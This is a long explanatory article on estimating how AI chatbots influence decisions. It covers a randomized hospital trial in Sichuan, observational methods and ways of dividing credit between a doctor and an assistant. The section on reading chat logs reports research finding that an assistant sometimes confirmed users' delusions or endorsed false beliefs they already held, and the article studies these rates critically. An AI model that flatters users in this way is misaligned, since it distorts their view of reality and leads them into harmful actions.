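Only a doctor could write the prescriptions and order the tests that the researchers counted. The chatbot could affect these outcomes only by changing what patients knew, said or asked for, and the doctor then had to respond. Among survey respondents who reported using the chatbot, 81% said they had told the doctor about it.

The records also suggest that the chatbot had its effect during the consultation, by changing what doctors ordered. Patients who were offered the chatbot were about as likely as those who weren't to buy the medicines their doctor prescribed and complete the tests they were sent for.

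An experiment that holds the doctor's orders fixed would miss this kind of influence. The trial in Sichuan measured the chatbot's total effect on patients who had already booked a visit, and the doctor's response is part of that effect.

An expert might also resist the AI's advice, as in the model of a surgeon who exaggerates to offset it. Doctors' decisions in the trial moved toward the chatbot's advice on average, so they cannot have offset it fully, though some may have resisted in part. The records show only what a doctor finally ordered, so they don't distinguish a doctor who argued for an antibiotic and then gave in from one who never suggested it.

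How much the chatbot mattered depended on the doctor. In a survey after the trial, 171 of the 179 doctors answered questions about their attitudes. These are the effects of the offer, in percentage points, among doctors who gave different answers:

| Doctor's view | Prescriptions | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients' outside medical knowledge is "very helpful"** | −10.4 | +9.4 |
| **Any less favorable answer** | −3.5 | +0.7 |
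| **Strongly agrees that patients should closely follow recommendations** | −3.2 | +1.5 |
| **Any weaker answer** | −6.8 | +4.6 |

Doctors who insisted on their authority prescribed somewhat less to patients who were offered the chatbot. The reduction was three times as large among doctors who welcomed outside knowledge. Almost all of the increase in testing came from these doctors' patients, but the difference in testing between the two groups of doctors could be due to chance.

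These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because doctors' open-mindedness was not randomly assigned. Open-minded doctors may work in different specialties or see different patients. Doctors also answered the survey after a month in which some of their patients had used the chatbot, which could have shaped their answers.

Doctors may have ordered more tests because patients asked for them, or because a well-informed, less deferential patient seemed more likely to complain or sue. The increase was concentrated among doctors who like informed patients, and there is no obvious reason for that if fear of complaints was the main cause. The researchers think patients' requests are the better explanation, but they can't rule out the other.

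The effect also depended on doctors' earlier prescribing habits. The offer reduced prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine by 2.8 points among doctors who had prescribed it more than their department's median before the trial, and by only 0.5 points among the rest. For antibiotics, the reductions were 2.2 and 0.3 points. Some of this difference arises because a doctor who rarely prescribes antibiotics has few prescriptions to cut.

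### Other patients and later visits

The researchers found no spillovers. Exposed doctors' patients who had no link received prescriptions and tests at about the same rates as patients of unexposed doctors. The difference between the two groups of doctors disappeared as soon as the trial ended. These results support the main comparison, because the doctors don't appear to have carried the chatbot's influence over to the "not offered" group.

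It is weaker evidence about what would happen if most patients used AI. Only about one in twelve of the exposed doctors' online patients used the chatbot. The share among all their patients was even lower, because about a third of the hospital's patients walked in without booking online. Doctors who wouldn't change their habits after hearing the same warning from one patient in twelve might well do so if they heard it from half.

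The researchers also followed the patients' later visits, from October to December 2025, when the chatbot links no longer worked. The effect on prescriptions had disappeared. Testing was still 1.6 percentage points higher among patients who had been offered the chatbot for their first visit in the trial, against an average of 21%. This estimate is only marginally significant, so it may be due to chance. If the effect is real, it may be because people kept consulting other AI tools, or because a single conversation left some patients more inclined to ask for tests.

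### Less willing to follow advice?

After their visits, patients could take a short survey for a small payment. Among those who had been offered the chatbot, 84.5% said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% in each of the other two groups. Adjusted for patients' characteristics and which doctor they saw, the estimated drop was 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 7.8. Patients offered the chatbot also reported slightly less satisfaction and less smooth communication.

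Only 13% of patients responded, and the rate was lower among those offered the chatbot (11%) than among those who weren't (13.5%). That difference alone could account for much of the result. If about 150 more patients offered the chatbot had responded, matching the comparison group's rate, and all of them had intended to comply fully, the share intending to do so would have been 87.5% instead of 84.5%. The drop is also surprisingly large. If respondents used the chatbot at the same rate as patients in general, a 4-point drop among everyone offered it would mean a 24-point drop among users. Users may have been more likely to respond, which would make the implied drop smaller but the respondents less typical.

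Exposed doctors were more likely than unexposed ones to say that patients described their symptoms very clearly (25% against 19%), but 6 percentage points less likely to call them very compliant. With only 171 doctors, neither difference is reliable. The hospital's records of purchases and completed tests, which don't depend on who answers a survey, show no drop in compliance.

### What the trial leaves open

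Every patient in the analysis saw a doctor, so the results don't show how the chatbot would affect someone who relies on it alone. In terms of the scan example, the trial covers only the column with the expert, so it can't show whether the doctor weakens or strengthens the chatbot's influence. It also can't isolate the effect of the chatbot's slant, because all the patients with a link had the same chatbot. We don't know whether one that raised fewer concerns about drugs and more about tests would have pushed decisions the other way.

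The complier effect describes only the 17% who used the chatbot. Nobody knows how the other 83% would have responded. They were older on average, and people who decline an assistant may be harder for it to persuade. If a redesigned invitation raised take-up to 50%, the prescription rate would fall by about 13 percentage points if the new users responded as strongly as the first ones, and by about 9 if they responded half as strongly.

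The trial also can't show whether care improved. Doctors in China prescribe antibiotics and traditional medicine more than many experts think they should, so some of the prescriptions that patients no longer got were probably unnecessary. But those two categories together fell by 3.7 points, and prescriptions of any kind fell by 4.6, so some patients seem to have gone without other drugs too. No independent doctor judged which prescriptions patients needed. The small drop in return visits could mean patients were healthier, or just felt less need to come back. Total spending hardly changed on average, because patients spent less on drugs and apparently more on tests.

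The Australian university UNSW (2025) describes an experiment in which simulated patients consulted a different Chinese chatbot, ERNIE Bot, about asthma or unstable angina. It made the right diagnosis in 77% of 384 consultations, but 92% of the consultations involved unnecessary lab tests. If the Sichuan chatbot had a similar weakness, some of the extra tests its users received would have been unnecessary.

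### Other trials of chatbots before a visit

The chatbot in Sichuan advised only the patient, but one called PreA, tested at two other hospitals in western China, also wrote a report for the doctor. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients in waiting rooms to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist as usual. The final analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. PreA asked about the patient's history for about three and a half minutes, then listed possible diagnoses and suggested tests in the report, which the specialist read before the consultation.

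Patients who used PreA alone had 28.7% shorter consultations (3.1 minutes instead of 4.4). The reduction was about 24% after including the time doctors spent reading reports. Patients also found communication easier, unlike the survey respondents in Sichuan. But the PreA patients knew which group they were in, which may have affected their ratings.

Tao and colleagues found no detectable effect on clinical decisions. They trained a classifier on part of a sample of 876 clinical notes to tell whether a patient had used PreA, and it performed close to chance on the rest. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes did not differ significantly either. These findings are hard to reconcile with the Sichuan results. Everyone in the PreA groups used the chatbot, so they should be compared with the estimated effect of use in Sichuan, a 16-point rise in testing. With about 300 notes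 per group, a rise that large should have been visible if the notes recorded tests reliably.

The PreA and Sichuan results may differ partly because of the data. About a quarter of the notes from PreA patients had nothing in the section on tests that the researchers could compare with the chatbot's report, whereas the Sichuan researchers had the hospital's actual orders. The chatbots also did different jobs. PreA mainly collected information for the specialist, and a busy specialist may find it easier to ignore a report than to ignore a patient who is asking for a scan. The hospital's message may also have affected non-users, which would make the Sichuan estimate too high.

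Tao and colleagues also report that PreA's suggested tests substantially agreed with the specialist's notes in 71% of cases. That figure doesn't measure PreA's influence, because it includes cases where the specialist would have ordered the same tests without PreA.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a Google trial, compared a chatbot that led US adults through a structured preparation with a basic chatbot built on the same model. Among people who answered a survey right after the conversation, 74% of those using the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57% of those using the basic one. Everyone had a chatbot, so the 17-point gap shows the effect of the structure but not what either version adds to ordinary preparation.

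The analysis also loses some of the protection of random assignment, because Tan and colleagues randomized 5,960 people but analyzed only the 802 who had an eligible conversation about their health. People who persisted with the basic chatbot may have differed from those who persisted with the structured one. There are signs of this in the data, as 35% of conversations in the structured group were about a visit to a specialist, compared with 23% in the basic group. The Sichuan researchers avoided this problem by keeping everyone who received the offer and attended the visit, then adjusting for take-up. Google's trial also provides little evidence about the visits themselves, because only 59 people in the follow-up survey had seen a clinician by then.

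Google has also tested AMIE, a chatbot that takes a medical history and suggests diagnoses, at a clinic in Boston. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, 98 patients used it up to five days before an appointment, and their doctors received the transcript. AMIE's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of the cases. The study had no comparison group, as Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes interviews in which researchers asked patients how AMIE had affected the visit compared with usual care, but patients could only guess how the same visit would have gone without it.

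## Can influence be estimated without an experiment?

Most assistants reach the public without a randomized trial like the one in Sichuan. Researchers must then rely on surveys, chat logs and records of what people decided, and they need some assumption in place of random assignment.

### Users and non-users

Suppose a doctor recommends a treatment to 200 patients. A hundred of them doubt the doctor, and half of these will refuse the treatment whatever a chatbot says. The other hundred trust the doctor, and 10% of these will refuse. Doubters are more likely to look for a second opinion, so 80 of them consult a chatbot, compared with 20 of the trusting patients:

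| | Users | Users who refuse | Non-users | Non-users who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doubt the doctor** | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| **Trust the doctor** | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| **All patients** | 100 | 42 | 100 | 18 |

The refusal rate is 42% among users and 18% among non-users, although the chatbot hasn't changed anyone's mind. This is *confounding*, in which something else (here, doubt) affects both whether people use the chatbot and what they decide. Confounding can also hide a benefit. If the chatbot had persuaded 16 of the doubting users to accept the treatment, 26% of users would still have refused, compared with 18% of non-users.

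Comparing doubters only with other doubters removes the false gap, because 50% of them refuse with or without the chatbot. But the researcher has to know who the doubters are. If a questionnaire puts one patient in five in the wrong group, users in each group would still appear to refuse about 18 points more often than non-users, so the adjustment would remove only about a quarter of the original 24-point gap.

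### Before and after

Comparing people with themselves at an earlier time controls for differences between people that don't change, such as a general distrust of doctors. But people usually consult an assistant because something has just changed. A patient may ask about a scan because the pain has got worse, and would then be more likely to book one that week anyway.

Iannelli and Ai (2026), of Scrunch AI, measured this problem with web searches in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*. They used a panel of people who had agreed to share their chatbot use, browsing and Google searches. When people got an AI answer in the middle of a stretch of browsing, they searched more over the next half hour than at ordinary times of day. The researchers then picked moments when the same people had been browsing about as much but had not received an AI answer. The increase in searching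 after these moments was 76% as large, so most of the apparent effect of the AI answers was activity already under way.

Comparing users with other people who had been similarly active over the past 30 days, which is closer to the usual method, did not help. A before-and-after comparison erred in the opposite direction. It made the AI answer seem to cut searching by half, because people were searching even more in the half hour before the answer than in the half hour after it. Comparing with moments of similar recent activity worked best, reducing the apparent effect from 2.87 extra searches per hour to 0.79.

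Changes over several days can mislead in the same way. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. The model used personal information about some participants but not others. Participants' views of the model's competence and usefulness changed mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Someone who followed only the users of the personalized version would probably have attributed these changes to personalization.

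### Asking people what influenced them

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot's instructions varied between these groups. The ninth discussed a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the first eight groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

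People can follow advice without being influenced by it. When patients in the scan example hear from both advisers, 60 in 100 have the scan. All 60 could truthfully say they followed the assistant's advice, but 50 of them would have had the scan without it.

In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The 16-point difference is a better guide to the advice's marginal influence than the 75.6%, but it doesn't measure that influence, because the groups received different advice and trying a new board game may be easier than confronting a manager. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show how many would have done the same things without one.

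People who said they had followed the advice also reported greater improvements in well-being. This link was at least as strong in the hobby group, so it may reflect differences between people more than the effect of the advice. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been more motivated to change from the start, or may have reported what they thought the researchers expected. They also point out that people may misremember what they did. People were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them. Surprising advice is less likely to match what someone already planned, so this finding suggests that the advice changed some behavior. But the evidence is weak because the researchers did not control how surprising the advice was.

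A survey can instead ask people directly how much the AI influenced their decision. Rahman and colleagues did this in their stock-ranking experiment, and could compare the answers with the rankings people gave before and after the conversation. Tailoring the arguments increased participants' average rating of the AI's influence from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale, and made them more likely to change their rankings. On average, participants noticed some of the extra influence.

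Participants' reports of influence were less accurate in another comparison. Those whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved further toward it, but they did not report detectably more influence and were less likely to think the AI was right. Part of the extra movement occurred because someone who already agrees with the AI can't move any closer. Even so, a researcher who relied on reported influence would have largely missed the difference in movement. The scale also has no natural unit, so a score of 5.20 can't be converted into a number of changed decisions. Ratings of the advice are no more reliable. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found the AI much more convincing than a person, but did not give detectably different amounts to charity.

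### Reading the chat logs

Conversation logs record what the user asked, what the assistant recommended and in what order, without relying on anyone's memory. They can also set a rough upper limit on some kinds of influence. If an assistant mentions refusing treatment in only 5% of its conversations, its arguments for refusing can't have changed the decisions of more than 5% of users, assuming one conversation each. But logs usually don't show what the doctor said, and they never show what the user would have done without the assistant.

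In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest published attempt to find harmful influence in logs, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a user ends up with false beliefs, or with value judgments or actions that don't fit the user's own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values or later actions, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, such as when the assistant confirms a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations.

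The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the figures could also overstate Claude's causal influence. The most common way the assistant could distort beliefs was by endorsing what users already thought, often at their request. Someone who arrives convinced that a colleague is stalking them and then confronts the colleague might have done so without any encouragement, or friends may have encouraged it too. Classification errors also matter at rates this low, since wrongly flagging one conversation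 in 2,000 would be enough to produce the whole 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise.

Trends in logs are also hard to interpret. In conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The assistant may have changed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right. The logs are good evidence about how often certain kinds of conversation happen in a population, and much weaker evidence about what those conversations caused. (Courts that rely on one person's log face a similar problem, which a later section covers.)

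### Outages, bans and staggered releases

Sometimes an outside event changes who can use an assistant, for reasons unrelated to the users' decisions. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*, and it can come close to random assignment.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages to study investors. Chong describes the method in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. The researchers found eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume during the outages was roughly 10% below average. The drop began only about half an hour after ChatGPT went down, which suggests that investors were using it to digest information rather than to place orders. The drop was also larger for companies that had released news that day.

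The key assumption is that nothing else affecting trading changed at the same time. The outages came on different days and at different hours, so regular trading patterns are unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers also checked the news for other services that had failed at the same times. Heavy demand can also cause an outage. If big news sends investors to both ChatGPT and the market, trading would tend to be high during outages, and the study would understate the drop. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that retail investors traded 5.6% less during outages. The result held after leaving out days with company news or major economic announcements. A placebo test, which looks for the effect where there should be none, found nothing significant.

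An outage leaves brokers, doctors and other advisers in place, so it is closer to the right comparison than a contest between an AI and a human. It measures the total effect of access, including any calls people make to their broker because the chatbot is down. But a drop in trading volume during an outage may reflect delays rather than changed decisions, as when an investor waits two hours for ChatGPT to return and then makes the same trade.

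Researchers could use the same method in medicine. Suppose 30% of patients normally consult an assistant before a visit, but only 10% manage to during an outage, and refusals of treatment fall from 20% to 18%. The outage reduced use by 20 points and refusals by 2, so using the assistant raises refusals by an estimated 2 / 0.20, or 10 points, among the patients whom the outage stopped. The calculation is the same as for the offer in Sichuan, except that it divides by the change in use, because some people use an assistant even during an outage. As more people keep a second chatbot on their phones, an outage of one service will change use less and give a less precise estimate.

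A national ban lasts longer but is easier to get around. Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes research that used the ban to study the stock market value of Italian firms, and *Beyond Code* (2025) used it to study software development. *Beyond Code* notes that some people probably kept using ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. If 40% of users did so, and the ban affected the rest equally, the measured effect would be 60% of the true one. These people are also likely to be the keenest users, so a ban may reveal the least about them.

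When an assistant's release is staggered, researchers can compare places that get it early with places that get it later. Suppose refusals rise from 20% to 27% in a region that has just received the assistant, and from 15% to 19% in a region that doesn't have it yet. A *difference-in-differences* estimate subtracts the second change from the first, giving an effect of 3 percentage points. This method assumes that refusals would have risen by 4 points in both regions if neither had received the assistant, but the regions can start at different levels.

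*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) applied this method to Change.org, a petition website that gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. Access to the tool changed how people wrote their petitions but not how the petitions fared. The main weakness is that Australia was the only comparison country, and it held a national referendum during those eleven weeks, in October 2023, which could have changed what Australians petitioned about. A second analysis that did not depend on Australia gave consistent results, which reduces this concern. The study measured the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it (an intention-to-treat effect). Because it studied a writing tool, it provides little evidence about the influence of advice.

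### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

When no natural experiment is available, researchers can adjust for the causes they have measured, but they may have missed one. They can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce the result by itself.

In the treatment example, users refused 42 / 18 = 2.33 times as often as non-users. Let *u* be how many times more common the hidden cause is among users, and let *d* be how many times it multiplies the risk of refusal. The largest ratio that the hidden cause can produce alone is

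*u* × *d* / (*u* + *d* − 1)

Doubt is four times as common among users (80% against 20%) and makes refusal five times as likely (50% against 10%). Doubt could therefore produce a ratio of up to 20 / 8 = 2.5, enough to explain the whole result.

A researcher who never measured doubt wouldn't know these two numbers, but could still calculate how large they would need to be. If *u* and *d* are equal, and *R* is the observed ratio, each must be at least

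*R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

The statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced this measure, the E-value, in 2017. It is 4.1 for the treatment example. In the lung cancer data from the first section, smoking multiplied the risk by 8.6, so its E-value is about 17, and it is hard to think of a hidden cause that strong.

An E-value of 4.1, which would be fairly reassuring in many fields, is less so here because people often consult an assistant when they are already leaning toward a decision, and that leaning is probably one of the strongest causes of what they decide. Marginal influence may also be small. In the scan example, the rise from 50% to 60% among patients who also hear from the doctor is a ratio of only 1.2, with an E-value of about 1.7. If worried patients were 1.7 times as common among users as among non-users, and worry made a scan 1.7 times as likely, the chatbot might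 have had no effect. An observational study could easily miss confounding of that size.

Researchers can also test a method on simulated data in which the true effect is zero. Iannelli and Ai did this by making the timing of AI answers depend on details of recent activity that their matching ignored. On their scale, 0 means no such dependence and 1 is a deliberately harsh test. Matching began to produce unacceptably large false effects at about 0.3. The real AI answers scored near 0, well below that threshold, but visits to shopping and news sites scored about 0.25, close to it. The test can't account for anything the logs didn't record, such as a user's existing intention to search.

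### Records that would help, and what they cost

The most useful addition would be a dated record of what patients intended to do after seeing the doctor but before opening the chatbot. Researchers could then compare users and non-users who were leaning the same way at the same stage. They would still need the non-users because people also change their minds without using a chatbot. Researchers would also need to ask how sure patients were, since someone who barely accepts a treatment is easier to sway than someone who is certain.

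Linked consultation notes would show what the doctor recommended. Researchers could then find the cases where the doctor and the assistant disagreed, which are the most useful for separating their influence. Hospital orders and pharmacy records would show the final decision without relying on the patient's memory. None of these records would show why one of two similar patients consulted the assistant and the other didn't, so some confounding could remain.

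These records are also very sensitive. A file that joins someone's chats to their medical notes could identify that person even without a name, and it might include doubts they have never told their doctor or family. Current methods protect privacy largely by avoiding such links. Sharma and colleagues had AI models classify the conversations and summarize them in groups, so that researchers did not read individual chats. Privacy restrictions also limited them to single conversations, so they could not follow a user to see what happened next. Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so their analysis of trends used rated conversations instead.

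Researchers can collect richer records when users consent. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined automated classification of more than 3 million conversations, which no human reviewed, with a survey of over 4,000 users and a 28-day randomized trial of 981 people. However, people who agree to share their records may differ from those who refuse, and other researchers may not get access to the data. Iannelli and Ai, for example, can't release their raw data and withheld the size of their panel as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't fully check the results.

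A hospital could reduce the risk by linking the records itself, with patients' consent, and keeping only a few coded facts about each case: the patient's initial leaning, what each adviser recommended, the dates and the final decision. It could then delete the conversations. Researchers would lose the arguments that might explain why patients changed their minds, but they could still estimate how often patients did so.

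## How can influence be divided among advisers who acted together?

Good records could show how often patients changed their minds, but not how to divide the credit when two advisers changed a patient's mind together. In the scan example, the advisers together raise the scan rate by 50 points, but their separate effects add up to 70 points.

One way to divide the 50 points is to add the advisers one at a time. Adding the assistant first raises the scan rate from 10% to 40%, so the assistant gets 30 points and the doctor gets the remaining 20. Adding the doctor first gives the doctor 40 points and the assistant 10. Both divisions add up to 50, and the percentages are no reason to prefer either.

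### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* avoids the choice by averaging what an adviser adds over every possible order. According to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, as a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players. Two advisers have only two possible orders:

assistant: (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 points

doctor: (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 points

With two advisers, each adviser's Shapley value equals their main effect. With three or more, the two measures generally differ because the Shapley value gives extra weight to the cases where an adviser comes first or last.

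*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four axioms for dividing an effect, and the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four. The shares must add up to the whole effect (efficiency). An adviser who adds nothing to any combination of the others gets nothing (missingness). Two advisers who add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal shares (symmetry). If the effect is the sum of two parts, an adviser's share of the whole must equal the sum of that adviser's shares of the parts (linearity, or additivity).

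Accepting efficiency means dividing the whole effect, including the part that comes from patients who would have followed either adviser. Under symmetry, the division can depend only on the numbers, so it has to ignore facts such as which adviser is a trained professional.

Additivity is harder to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They also describe a rule that satisfies the other axioms by dividing the effect equally among all advisers who contribute anything. In the scan example, that rule gives each adviser 25 points.

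But this equal rule gives one answer for the whole group and another when applied separately to each of the first hundred patients behind the scan table. Ten of them would follow only the assistant, twenty only the doctor, and twenty either one. The assistant gets all of the first ten and half of the last twenty, for a total of 20, and the doctor gets 30. Additivity requires the two answers to match, as they do with the Shapley value, which gives the assistant 20 and the doctor 30 either way.

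The axioms don't specify who counts as a separate adviser. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant input can change every other input's share. Suppose patients consult two chatbots that always agree, and hearing from both has the same effect as hearing from one. Including the second chatbot lowers the doctor's share from 30 points to about 27 and gives the two chatbots about 23 between them, although the second chatbot hasn't changed anyone's decision.

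### Does a share predict anything?

One of Kumar and colleagues' objections to using Shapley values to explain machine-learning models also applies here. They argue that the values "do not correspond to specific actions", because each value averages the effects of several different actions. The assistant's Shapley value of 20 points matches neither its effect on patients who have a doctor (10) nor its effect on those who don't (30).

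Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that the average describes an effect. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) calls the value a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here, 20 points is the effect of adding the assistant when a coin toss decides whether each patient hears from the doctor. A two-by-two trial could confirm this figure, but health services don't assign doctors at random. If 90% of patients see a doctor, the assistant's average effect is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30, or 12 points.

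A related reply is that the averaged numbers can at least be causal. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) explains that a do-Shapley value uses interventions, rather than correlations, to define what each combination is worth. The scan figures already meet this standard because they come from random assignment. The 30 and the 10 are therefore causal effects, but their average still applies only to an even mix of patients with and without a doctor.

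Others accept that the Shapley value is a rule of division but argue that people sometimes need one, as when several wrongdoers cause one harm and someone has to divide the damages. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, argue that the axioms fit basic principles of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), they defend a weighted version that accounts for responsibility as well as causation. For example, starting with the doctor in three calculations out of four would give the doctor 35 points and the assistant 15. These weights express a judgment about fault, so no experiment could supply them. This reply works for damages, but it gives a health service no reason to plan around the 20 points.

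### Two advisers who would each have been enough

When both advisers urge the scan, each of the twenty patients who would follow either one has it. This is *overdetermination*, where each of two causes would have been enough, so removing either one changes nothing. Each adviser's marginal influence on these patients is zero, but none of them would have had the scan without any advice, so it seems wrong to conclude that neither adviser caused it.

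Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of *actual causation*, meaning what caused a particular event, that can handle such cases. They still ask whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause, but they allow some other circumstances to change first. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) gives the example of a forest that burns down after a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match, either of which would have been enough. The lightning is a cause because the fire would have depended on it if the arsonist had not dropped the match, and the match is a cause by the same reasoning. The assistant is likewise a cause of the scan, because the scan would have depended on it if the doctor had said nothing.

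Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it lets us hold other circumstances as they actually were, but not change them. Since the doctor did speak, we can't imagine the doctor silent while testing whether the assistant was a cause. Neither adviser alone is therefore a cause, but the two together are, and each is "part of a cause". But if a patient needs to hear the advice from both, each adviser is a cause under every version.

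Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that one definition of actual causation is correct. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the Halpern-Pearl definitions as still the most influential, but notes that researchers keep finding counterexamples and proposing replacements. It adds that some have given up looking for a single definition.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) extends the original definition to give each cause a *degree of responsibility*. This is 1 / (*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. For the patient who would follow either adviser, the outcome would depend on one adviser if the other said nothing. That is one change, so each adviser's degree of responsibility is 1/2. With three advisers, any of whom the patient would follow, it would be 1/3 each.

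These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is necessary, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

The measures compare as follows for a single patient who hears from both advisers and has the scan because of their advice:

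| What the patient would do | Without the assistant | Assistant's Shapley value | Assistant's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow only the assistant** | No scan | 1 | 1 |
| **Follow only the doctor** | Scan | 0 | 0 |
| **Follow either one** | Scan | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Have the scan only if both urge it** | No scan | 1/2 | 1 |

In the last row, the Shapley value splits the scan between the two advisers, while the degree of responsibility treats each as fully responsible.

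### When one adviser settles the matter first

Now suppose the assistant persuades the patient, who books the scan that evening. The next morning the doctor recommends the same scan. The doctor's advice would have persuaded the patient too, but the patient had already decided. This is *preemption*, in which one cause brings about the outcome before a second sufficient cause can take effect. In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives.

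The patient's four potential outcomes are the same as in overdetermination, with no scan if there is no advice and a scan in the other three cases. The assistant's marginal influence is therefore still zero, and each adviser's Shapley value, calculated from those outcomes, is still 1/2. Even a perfect two-by-two trial could not distinguish the two situations, but a record of when the patient booked the scan might.

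Halpern and Pearl distinguish them by including the steps in between, such as whose advice led to the booking. The doctor's advice didn't lead to it. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the assistant, the patient never books, so the assistant is a cause. Removing the doctor changes nothing, whatever facts we hold fixed, because the patient had already booked. The doctor is therefore not a cause and has a degree of responsibility of 0.

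The assistant's degree is less clear. It is 1 if we may hold fixed that the doctor's advice didn't lead to the booking. But this means imagining a patient who hears only from the doctor and doesn't book, even though the patient would follow the doctor's advice. Chockler and Halpern suggest we might rule out such unreasonable scenarios. We would then have to imagine the doctor saying nothing, which counts as one change and lowers the assistant's degree to 1/2.

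### Decisions shared by people and AI

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) applied the Shapley value to simulated treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, an AI recommended a treatment and a clinician accepted or overrode it. Across 600 failed treatments, the researchers found 8,728 alternative actions that would very probably have saved the patient.

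Changing one action also changes what the clinician and the AI do later. The sum of the effects that passed through each of them separately differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, whereas their Shapley values always added up to the joint effect. The clinician's Shapley value fell as the clinician trusted the AI more, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode it. This makes sense as a description of whose later choices mattered, but it would be a strange way to assign blame, because a clinician could avoid blame by approving everything unread.

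The researchers suggest a more careful use. In one case, if the clinician had overridden the AI at a single step, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Part of that effect depended on how the AI would have responded afterwards, which the clinician might not have been able to predict. If that part is excluded, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame. The calculation requires a model of how the patient and both decision-makers would have behaved. The simulation provided this model, along with assumptions about chance events, but a hospital would not have one.

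Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that Shapley values and measures based on actual causation tend to put more blame on whoever contributes more. They instead compare decisions made with an AI against decisions a human would have made alone, which is close to measuring marginal influence. In one of their examples, an AI grades essays and can pass difficult ones to a person. If the person would have avoided a mistake that the AI made, the AI and whoever designed its rule for asking for help are responsible. If the person would have made the same mistake, the AI and the designer are still responsible unless the AI asked for help. Asking would not have changed the outcome, so this part of the framework assesses what the AI should have done rather than its effect.

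Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use the degree of responsibility to investigate accidents involving AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Their system first discards commands that never took effect, so a preempted command gets 0. If two commands would each have been enough to cause the accident, each gets 1/2. The system then checks each supposed cause by rerunning the events without it. This works fully only if all influence between the participants passes through a recorded channel and the software is exactly repeatable. Neither condition holds when a patient talks to a chatbot, a doctor and a sister.

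### Choosing a measure

A health service that wants to predict what would happen if it removed the assistant should use marginal influence. If removal would also change who sees a doctor, it should use the total effect instead. For patients who will see the doctor anyway, the Shapley value would be twice the actual effect of removing the assistant.

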